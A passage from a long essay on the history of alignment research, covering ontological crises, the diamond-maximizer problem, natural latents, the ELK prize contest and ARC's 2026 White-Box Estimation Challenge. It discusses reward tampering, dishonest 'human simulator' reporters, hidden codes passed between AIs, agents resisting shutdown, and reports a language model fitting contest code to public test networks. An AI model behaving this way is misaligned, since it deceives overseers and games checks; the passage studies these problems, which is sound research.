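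He represents the agent's model of the world as a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the sensors give a reading. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ contains the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The utility function *U* assigns each hidden state a number, with higher numbers for states that better serve the goal.

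De Blanc could have avoided the problem by defining *U* on sensor readings, as Hutter does with rewards, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this option because programmers care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may manipulate it.

Now the agent replaces its old model *O*₀ with a more accurate one, *O*₁. The new model has the same actions and sensors but different states, so *U* is not defined on them. De Blanc looks for a map *φ* from the new states to the old ones. To find the value of a new state, the agent translates it into an old state and looks up the value there, which gives the new utility function *U* ∘ *φ*. If a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, its value is a weighted average of their values.

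#### Choosing the map

De Blanc wants *φ* to depend on how the states behave, not on their labels. If the two models have nearly the same structure, *φ* should match each state with its counterpart. He looks for *φ* together with a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.

The agent can then predict the result of an action in two ways. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its current state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. Good maps make the two predictions agree. They should also work in the opposite direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. He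 chooses the maps that minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

The sums run over the agent's actions. (In the printed formula, the two terms for sensor readings have an extra factor, which is a slip judging by the text around it.)

#### The corridor, worked through

The example is the corridor that turns out to have five places and not four. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The program found several different local optima. The best result from ten runs was this:

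| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end, so only place 4 had any value in the old model. In the new model, place 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent goes to the right-hand end, as it should.

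This is a lenient test, because the sensors already identify the right-hand end. An agent with the goal of *seeing* the right-hand end would have behaved the same way without any translation. Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. Using the same map, new place 4 gets a value of 1 and new place 3 gets about 0.5, so the agent goes to place 4. That is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, which was the same place in the old corridor. The procedure can't determine which one they meant, because it uses only the structure of the two models.

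De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but by his figures the middle of the five places maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

He calls the method ad hoc, says it is too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if time steps differ in length, or if the models are continuous. He also suggests setting up the problem differently, by giving the agent one model with values for only some of its states and having it generalise to the rest. He proposes studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

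In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem was important but called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because so many philosophical questions were unsettled. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two distributions. The paper doesn't explain the choice.

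### The diamond maximizer

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that without a solution to this problem we can't even define what it means for an agent to achieve its goals. He starts from a score that Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed for agents that seek reward:

*LH*(*A*) = Σ 2^(−⟨*M*⟩) · *R*_*M*(*A*)

Here *A* is the agent, the sum runs over computable environments *M*, and ⟨*M*⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify *M*, so simpler environments count for more. *R*_*M*(*A*) is the total reward the agent receives in *M*. This is a precise problem, and AIXI shows how to get a high score in principle. But an agent can score well by taking control of its own rewards. If it is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces, it can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

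Soares wants to replace *R*_*M*(*A*) with the amount of diamond the agent creates. *M* may be any program, and nobody can say in general where such a program represents carbon atoms. Until somebody can, the new score is undefined. He calls this problem ontology identification, cites de Blanc's paper as a preliminary study, and says it remains open.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital (a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment problems), considers the obvious fix. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms and every carbon atom is an object of type 6. The AI can then easily count diamond by looking for type-6 objects bonded to four others. The article calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

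The real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so AIXI-atomic will see the results of quantum experiments that don't fit its hypotheses. A person who saw these results would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, plus electrons. AIXI-atomic can't consider this possibility. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what AIXI-atomic's camera shows. AIXI-atomic will then try to make diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It is hard to predict what it would do in our universe, and there is no reason to expect it to make diamond here.

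The programmers need a rule that connects the old goal to the new physics. Arbital reports that there is no candidate formula for one. Even a good rule might leave some cases to people's values, such as whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two extra neutrons but forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon. The article compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many but not all of the features we value in people.

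An AI would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. A practical system would reason about wings when designing aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might often find a more efficient way to represent the same thing. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such multi-level models, even with unlimited computing power.

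One suggestion in the article is to restrict the AI to hypotheses written in a language of causes, so that programmers could point to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the best hypothesis in that language might still be a simulation of some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it. One commenter thought the difficulty arose only from using diamonds as the example.

### Concepts that are certain to translate

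John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked since 2023 on the more limited question of which concepts one agent can be sure of finding in another agent's model. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains the observations with its own hidden variables, which may be completely different from the other's. The only restriction is that each agent's hidden variables must explain everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. Once you know the values of either agent's variables, learning *X*₁ doesn't help you predict *X*₂.

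They call this condition mediation. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. If each observation alone determines Alice's variable, then its value is something the observations have in common. Bob's variables explain everything the observations have in common, so they must determine Alice's variable too. In the other direction, Bob is allowed to use *X*₁ itself as his hidden variable, or to use *X*₂. Alice can be certain of a translation only if her variable can be translated in both cases, so each observation must determine it.

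The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. You can estimate it accurately from any sizeable region of the gas. Once you know it, you can get almost no further information about one region from the details of a distant one. So anyone who predicts both regions correctly and explains why they are related must have variables that determine the temperature, even if they have no word for it. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal could in principle use this to find its goal again after learning quantum physics.

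The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The two batches almost always have the same median, so either one nearly determines it, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

#### A conjecture that took sixteen months

The theorem would be of little use if natural latents were very rare. Wentworth and Lorell also defined a looser kind, called stochastic, whose value the observations need not fully determine. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, at least approximately, one of the stricter kind exists too. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*,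 but one step turned out to be invalid and they couldn't repair it. They published a new proof in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on the conjecture, which mainly affects how widely the theorem applies.

#### What is still open

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, but an agent usually replaces a model because the old one made a wrong prediction. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will reach the right end in three steps, and the new model predicts that it won't. The theorem applies only to observations on which the models agree. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers acknowledged that they have no general guarantee for models that agree only roughly, though there are partial ways around this.

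A reader there also objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. In the SmartVault, for example, the camera's picture doesn't determine whether the diamond is there, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation.

Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as a first step, and note that even where a translation exists, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which variables. If a goal doesn't correspond to a natural latent, there is still no general rule for carrying it into a new model, and no agreed way to settle cases like carbon-14 or the third place in the corridor.

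### From unsolved to hard

MIRI's argument gives good reason to think that people lack a concept they need, but it doesn't show how hard that concept is to find. More than a century passed between Poe's essay and Shannon's paper, but few people were trying to program a chess machine during that time.

How much we learn from a failure depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the problem was easy. Here is an invented example. Suppose we start with even odds that a problem is easy or hard, and that a hard one has a 5% chance of being solved by the effort made. If an easy one had a 60% chance, then after a failure the probability that the problem is hard is

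0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

If the effort was so small that even an easy problem had only a 10% chance, the probability is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

and we have learned almost nothing. Twenty independent efforts of the second kind would bring it to about 75%, but attempts by the same few people with the same ideas are not independent.

Little effort went into these problems. De Blanc tested his procedure on a single example. When Soares described MIRI's approach in July 2015, the research team had three people, and he said they had far more open problems than they could work on. Tiling agents were studied for longer, about nine years by Yudkowsky's account, but only on paper. Two people did most of the work on natural latents, and their conjecture shows that a year of failure can be a misleading sign of a problem's difficulty. At the start of 2026, neither had managed to prove it and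 a published proof had failed, but by August they had proved it.

MIRI also deliberately chose problems that few others were likely to work on. This is a sensible way for a small organisation to spend its time, but it means we can learn little about how hard alignment is from the fact that these problems are unsolved.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they relied not on counting failed attempts but on seeing that nobody had even a candidate solution, which is worse than having several that don't quite work. This is a fair description of the field at the time, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a problem can look hopeless until someone has the missing idea. MIRI itself later changed its strategy.

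Christiano and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from ELK. They had no solution either, but they saw no sign that they were stuck. They still had strategies to try, including some whose counterexamples they considered weak. And after a small team has worked on a problem for a short time, it would look much the same whether it was easy or hard.

#### What a proof can add

A proof that no solution exists would be much stronger evidence than a failure to find one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove something like this for a restricted class of methods. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network that shows which variables affect which others. The variables include the AI's answers and the feedback it receives. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers ask it whether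 the sun was shining. The developers can't observe the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Then the method may produce an agent that gives whatever answers the evaluator would believe, rather than an honest one. This is the human simulator with its assumptions stated exactly. The result is worse if the evaluator does make mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, because then every agent that performs optimally is dishonest.

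The title overstates the theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that such a method can't guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by looking at how they work inside, such as the penalties on computing time that Christiano and colleagues found hard to defeat. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty that concerned de Blanc and Soares. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model of the world.

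## The view that posed problems recruit and focus researchers

MIRI had more open problems than people to work on them, but newcomers who might have helped often couldn't tell where to start. Holden Karnofsky argued in early 2022 that ELK was a good place to begin. ARC, which was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Xu, had just opened a contest for proposals. Karnofsky wrote that the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC could hire, but he wanted people to enter even if they would never work there.

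His main reason was that the task is small. An entrant only has to make one move in the game between builder and breaker, not solve ELK or the whole of alignment, and the ELK report gives several examples of such moves. If someone then breaks their proposal, the same has happened to every proposal before it. There was also little earlier research to catch up on, and ARC had promised to try to answer any question about the rules, however basic.

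Karnofsky thought that trying the problem would improve people's judgment. He found it easier to ask good questions when he was trying to solve something than when he was only reading about it. He compared this to visiting a charity before recommending it, which doesn't settle whether the charity is good but is still very useful. In his view, plenty of people and money were available to reduce the risk from AI, but nobody knew how hard alignment was or which well-defined research would help. He also thought that people recruiting others into alignment research ought to know what the work was like.

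The contest could also show who was good at this kind of research. ARC worried that suitable people weren't applying because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky believed that a good hire mainly needed to keep asking naive questions until they were satisfied with the answers, and an employer can't easily see that on a CV.

He was on ARC's board, so he had an interest in the contest's success. But he warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and that just about everyone would find the contest "time-consuming, difficult, confusing and possibly frustrating".

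### The ELK contest

ARC offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described, even if a new one defeated it. It offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It could pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew and for new counterexamples. ARC explained in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it wouldn't reward only new ideas, because a major purpose of the prizes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

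Entrants could email a rough outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether they were on the right track. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries had to deal with too. ARC told entrants that it suspected better training data would never be enough, and that it was most interested in strategies that used the model's internal structure. Four people received a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest.

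ARC judged the entries in two batches. The first contained 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC announced $70,000 in prizes for them in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). Karnofsky also entered, and would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on the board.

Many more people entered in the second month, and ARC received 197 proposals in total. According to *ELK prize results* (2022), it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but none of $50,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

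### Three ideas and how they fail

#### A reporter that another AI finds useful

When two different situations look the same on camera, only the direct translator's answers differ, so the owners could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick any story that fits the video.

ARC credits sixteen people or teams with a better version. In it, the owners train a second AI that receives the reporter's answers and uses them to work out something else, such as the numbers inside the predictor. They reward the reporter if its answers help. True statements about the room should help much more than randomly chosen stories, especially if the second AI has limited computing power.

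The simplest way to break this approach is for the reporter to use a hidden code, sending information to the second AI through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants who hadn't dealt with this problem received at most an honourable mention. Other entrants limited the reporter to a few possible answers and required those answers to be consistent with each other.

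To defeat these entries, the breaker has to assume that the reporter can still invent some details freely. An extreme example is what is happening on the far side of the moon, which has no connection to the other answers. The owners could avoid such irrelevant questions. But when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter can use those for its code. ARC considered the breaker's assumption a substantial extra one about the world, so it gave these entries prizes.

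#### A reporter that changes its answers gradually

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize in the first batch, for the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a thief repeats a theft many times, putting a screen in front of the camera while taking the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a person watching can't see it happen.

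Very little has changed in the room since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers barely change. The human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". The owners could penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little.

This works only if similar internal states stand for similar situations. A predictor might store its information as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one of them would barely change the list but could reverse that sentence's meaning, and the direct translator would have to reverse its answer. The owners could try to make the predictor use a smoother representation, but events in the world can also change abruptly. A slightly different push can send a ball to a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that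 avoided these problems.

#### A sequence of reporters

Some machine learning researchers expect that if they train a system to be honest early on, it will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates. Three prizewinning entries used a similar idea. The owners train a series of predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, each a little more complex than the last, with a reporter *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ for each. They require the difference between each reporter and the next to be simple, but not the final reporter itself.

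For the first predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions. From then on, adjusting an honest reporter slightly should always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator.

The breaker replies that a predictor can acquire a completely new way of making forecasts. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. You can predict it cell by cell, or in terms of gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. There may be no intermediate method, but a predictor can still switch gradually by averaging the two forecasts and slowly giving the new one more weight.

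The reporter can't change as gradually as the predictor. As soon as the predictor gives the new way of forecasting any weight, an honest reporter needs a complete second translation, and adding a human simulator may be easier. The resulting reporter would probably translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people for the rest.

### Many proposals, fewer ideas

ARC received more good entries than it expected, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

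The similarity of the proposals is fairly good news for recruitment. Someone who reads the ELK report and arrives at ARC's own ideas within a few weeks can probably do ARC's kind of work. The similarity also suggests that the problem was clear enough for strangers to work on it under the same rules. The contest did less well as a way of buying new ideas, and we also learn little from such similar proposals about how hard ELK is.

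The contest's design encouraged this convergence. All the entrants started from the same report and the same failed strategies. ARC told them which directions it thought promising, and paid for ideas it already had. With looser instructions, it might have received more unusual ideas, but also more entries it had no good way to judge.

The contest was hard to judge. ARC said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves. It warned that some interesting ideas hadn't won anything, so not winning was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. This is a bigger problem for entrants who use the result to decide whether they are suited to the field than for employers, who can look more closely at the people they might hire.

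### What happened to the people

One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later reviewed ELK's effects. This person got most of the benefit from seeing how ARC does research. Thinking through why a strategy would produce the human simulator also helped them better understand why alignment is hard.

According to the review, a small subculture grew up around ELK in January and February 2022. People held weekend retreats about it and discussed their strategies over lunch and dinner. Many junior researchers used it to find out for the first time whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

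The reviewer also had some sympathy for the view that so much shared attention had reduced independent thinking. Many people were confused about what ELK was for. They asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, and how the owners could get such a powerful predictor that wasn't already dangerous. Some wondered whether the reporter would need to be superintelligent too, which would create a second alignment problem. Public debate about whether ELK addressed the core of alignment came seven to nine months after the report. By then, many newcomers had spent their first months in the field on it.

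A drawback of self-contained problems is that newcomers can work on them without knowing why anyone wants them solved. ARC could have reduced this confusion with a longer introduction, although the reviewer accepted that writing one might not have been worth ARC's time.

There is some evidence about what people who worked on ELK did next. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first batch for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. He later worked at ARC, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts research contests, lists him among the organisers of ARC's 2026 contest. Thane Ruthenis, another prizewinner, later won $11,000 in a different alignment contest. The reviewer persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend stayed and became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer thought ELK had sped up this move considerably, but didn't know whether the friend would have found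 another way in.

Those are only a few cases, and other winners were already in the field. Abram Demski, for example, was writing about agents for MIRI in 2019. People who found ELK discouraging and left the field are also less likely to have written about it. The contest probably brought a few people into alignment research sooner, but nobody has shown how many, or how many it put off.

### Contests with other kinds of problem

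An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general. It attracted 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10, according to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss such research. Its organisers paid between $10,000 and $20,000 per round. The difficulties they identified included the prize's lack of prestige and the excessive time they spent running it.

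The ELK contest did far better, which may be because a specific problem attracts more people than a general invitation. But ELK also offered much more money, and it came out just as several efforts to bring people into the field were expanding. It ran for only a couple of months, so ARC never had to keep people interested through a third or fourth round.

The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their results in 2023, set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, where an AI learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its designers intended. The other was the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The organisers received 118 entries and gave seven main prizes, worth $5,000 to $16,000.

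The shutdown problem is the more precise of the two, and some entrants proved theorems about it. Elliott Thornley, who won the largest prize, showed that under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then looked for the condition that a designer could most safely drop.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements conflict:

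- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action gives higher expected utility than another when the agent is shut down, and also when it isn't, the agent should prefer that action. This stops it from paying to change the chance of shutdown.

Four actions are enough to produce a contradiction. Here is an example with invented numbers.

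| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The second requirement makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the first makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the agent picks, it prefers another.

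You can check this proof without sharing anyone's intuitions about AI, and use it to identify which requirement any proposed solution gives up. The winning entries on goal misgeneralization were less definite. Ruthenis won the top prize for proposing a mathematical framework. John Wentworth, one of the judges, didn't find the proposal particularly promising, but thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. ARC had judged ELK entries similarly, allowing entrants to win with strategies that didn't work.

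### A contest with an automatic score

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest that doesn't depend on judges in the same way. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) sets a task in mechanistic estimation, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its outputs. ARC wants such methods because a highly intelligent AI might recognise a test and behave well during it.

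Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a small neural network. The weights are random, and nobody has trained the network to do anything. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, layer *l* computes

*h*ₗ = max(0, *W*ₗ*h*ₗ₋₁).

The inputs *h*₀ are random numbers from a normal distribution. The program has to estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer over all possible inputs.

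The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average. Contestants may do this, but the score gives them a reason to look for something better. AIcrowd measures the program's mean squared error against an average over a very large number of samples, and counts the computation it used. In the later rounds, the score was

error × max(0.1, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation used, *B* is the budget, and lower scores are better.

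Taking more samples doesn't improve this score, except for programs that use less than a tenth of the budget *B*. With *n* samples, the error is about *V*/*n*, where *V* measures how much the outputs vary, and the total computation is *cn*, where *c* is the computation per sample. The score is therefore (*V*/*n*) × (*cn*/*B*) = *Vc*/*B*, and *n* cancels out. An entrant called amalgonim pointed this out, and another, jamesrahenry, included it in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of contestants' published methods. To do better, contestants must reduce the computation per sample, make each sample more informative, or find a method that doesn't need samples.

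The contest had a warm-up and two phases with prizes. Phase 1 offered $50,000, including $40,000 for the best scores, as AIcrowd announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 offered $100,000, including $80,000 for scores. The rest was for the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC judges itself.

#### Results so far

The warm-up network had 8 layers of 256 neurons, and the Phase 1 network had 32 layers. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, which weren't what ARC mainly hoped to learn about. For Phase 2 the organisers made the network wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make mechanistic methods more competitive (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

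This seems to have worked. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* (2026) describes the method of a one-person team that ranked about tenth in September. The program calculates how the mean, covariance and skewness of the neurons' values change from layer to layer, and it scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code, while the entrant chose the directions and ran the experiments.

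504aldo published the code and 25 ideas that hadn't worked more than a month before Phase 2 closed on October 17. One reader counted thirteen identical submissions from other accounts. Another reader, ranked around 80th, changed a single constant and improved the score by 3.5%. A third tested one of the claims on their own system and got a different result. The two had measured different quantities, but the exchange uncovered a mistake in 504aldo's write-up.

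Contestants in Phase 1 also built on each other's work. According to jamesrahenry's August update to the census, one entrant combined two other published approaches and got a lower error than either. Another proved that no fixed set of sample points, within a broad class and of the same size, could be much better than the one several teams were using. These teams had also converged on the same construction independently, but in this contest people could measure whose version was better and by how much.

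### What changes when a program is the judge

ELK entrants had to convince Christiano and his colleagues, who read the proposals and thought about how to break them. In Phase 1 of the new contest, a team could submit up to 50 programs a day, each scored automatically. Neither the contestants nor the language models many of them use need ARC's intuitions about which arguments count. ARC says it is running the contest partly to explore what such models can do.

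ARC was excited that it could now make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". It added in a footnote that the problems in its previous contests had been "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". ELK was the focus of ARC's research in early 2022, so "more pedagogical" presumably describes the ELK contest. If so, ARC sees that contest much as Karnofsky did, more as a way to teach and find people than to solve the problem.

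One difficulty with an automatic score is that contestants can cheat. ARC warned at the start that contestants could easily hack the program that counts computation. During Phase 1, marius_binner asked in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026) about a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This suggested that someone had tailored it to the public networks. AIcrowd replied that only results on freshly generated networks would decide the prizes. It later removed the public leaderboard's top two entries, whose errors were lower than any published method could explain. For Phase 2, it banned all computation outside its own counting system.

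The contestants' own tools sometimes cheated. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and had a second language model check the first one's work. The check showed that the first model had fitted the program to the public test networks.

Scoring also discourages people from explaining what they did, because publishing a good method helps their rivals. ELK proposals, by contrast, were explanations, so ARC could learn from every one it read. The census contrasts score prizes, which "reward silence", with contribution prizes, which "reward publishing". One contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. Prizewinners must release their code under an open licence, as AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* explains, but this rule doesn't cover other contestants.

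Scores also don't fully capture what ARC wants. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* (2026) presents a mechanistic method and a separate program built to score well. The mechanistic method's score was about 18 times worse, so a contest that counted only scores would have ignored it. But on a comparison set of networks, it had about half the error of the more compute-intensive version of ARC's own method.

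ARC's judged prize is for this kind of work. In *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. It awards the prize at its own discretion, based mainly on written explanations. Human judgment therefore still has a role, although ARC now starts with the entries that score best.

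The need for a score also limits which problems a contest can use. Several people told ARC they would rather work on trained networks, which are what ARC ultimately cares about. ARC replied that such a contest would be harder to design, because contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a model that guesses the answer from the weights, and mechanistic methods would struggle to compete with it. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will be a first step towards methods for trained ones, but a good score on random networks doesn't show whether this is true.

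The biggest change to recruitment may come from language models. Karnofsky's case assumed that people who work on a problem come to understand it. One Phase 1 entrant had language models do almost all of the research, including coming up with ideas. The entrant tried using the models to create lessons for themselves but decided it wouldn't be fruitful. Another felt they had been "kind of worthless" because they couldn't picture the concepts well enough to suggest anything new. Both could still take part. ARC allows this but asks contestants to say how they used language models and to mark any explanation they haven't checked. To learn whether a high-scoring contestant understands the method, ARC still has to read what they wrote, as it did with ELK.

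## The view that unsolved problems misdirect research

A contest that draws people into months of work on a poor problem does harm, because they could have spent that time on another problem. Some sceptics dislike the worst-case standard, and others worry that people who share a problem will think alike. Sceptics also make three arguments against the problems themselves: that nobody will build the kind of AI described, that the main difficulty lies elsewhere, and that researchers learn more from models that actually fail than from imagined ones.

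### Problems about AI that nobody builds

Stuart Armstrong's post *AI ontology crises* discussed what could go wrong if an approach like de Blanc's failed. The analysis assumed that designers would define an agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in the same ontology. In October 2011, a reader replied that this was unlikely, and that the analysis was therefore about a tenth as useful as it would otherwise be.

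The reader also saw a problem within the picture, which is that an agent whose prior covers only one ontology can never adopt another. It will either become increasingly confused or find a way to describe its new observations in the old terms. Its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers meant. AIXI-atomic, which explains quantum physics by positing a giant classical computer, fails in this way. It never has the crisis de Blanc described, because it never replaces its ontology.

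The reader was criticising Armstrong's post, but part of the objection also applies to de Blanc. Although his agent does change its model of the world, it starts with a number for how much it values each state. Developers of today's large models don't specify such numbers. They adjust billions of parameters until the model behaves well in training, and nobody can identify the function *U* or the matrices *T* that de Blanc's formula needs.

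People who work on these problems often make such assumptions on purpose. *Ontology identification*, an account of the diamond problem, gives the agent unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the world it acts on, and no rivals like itself. These assumptions remove other difficulties so that readers can concentrate on one, which is reasonable if that difficulty also occurs in AI systems that people build.

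#### Goals that a network has learned

Armstrong later worked on a version of the problem for learned goals. In emails that Soares published in 2022, Armstrong describes a test that uses pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression, so a classifier can get every label right by using either one. It then receives unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Armstrong wanted the classifier to detect that two different features could explain its labels, and to treat each as a possible version of its goal.

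De Blanc's corridor has the same ambiguity, since the agent could count the third place from either end. The classifier has no explicit utility function, but it still has to extend a goal to cases where two descriptions of that goal give different answers. Similar mistakes can matter in medicine, where a system trained to recognise collapsed lungs may learn to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, because the drains are easier to see.

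So the worry still applies when a network learns its goal, but the problem is harder to state precisely. The assumptions that made de Blanc's problem unrealistic also gave it much of its precision. He could say where his agent ought to stand because he had written its goal himself. Armstrong could list the two features because he had designed the pictures. Nobody has a list of the possible goals for a large model trained on much of the internet.

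The 2011 reader had expected learned values to raise the more general question of how an AI extends them to any new situation. The reader thought an AI that did this well before a change of ontology would almost certainly do so afterwards, which would leave little reason to study ontological crises separately. Soares expects the opposite, at least when an AI's abilities grow suddenly.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the goal without using the AI's ontology. De Blanc considered defining it on sensor readings, and a comment on *A Sketch of a Value Learning Sovereign* mentions defining everything in terms of human behaviour. An AI that does what a person would do doesn't need to know which parts of its model are diamonds, but it is limited by what people understand. If its developers want it to use knowledge that people lack, they need some way to find out what it knows, which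 is the ELK problem.

ELK is less open to this objection, because Christiano and colleagues posed it for neural networks that learn by gradient descent. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the guess he published in 2016 about what powerful AI would look like describes AI in 2026 well. He had suggested that a large neural network, combined with memory and attention and trained partly by trial and error, might reach human-level ability. He is judging his own prediction, but its apparent success suggests that researchers can sometimes pose problems about the right kind of system years in advance.

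### Problems about the wrong difficulty

A problem can describe realistic AI and still leave out what makes alignment hard. In July 2022, Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most of them left out the hard part. By this he meant the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new areas but its alignment doesn't carry over.

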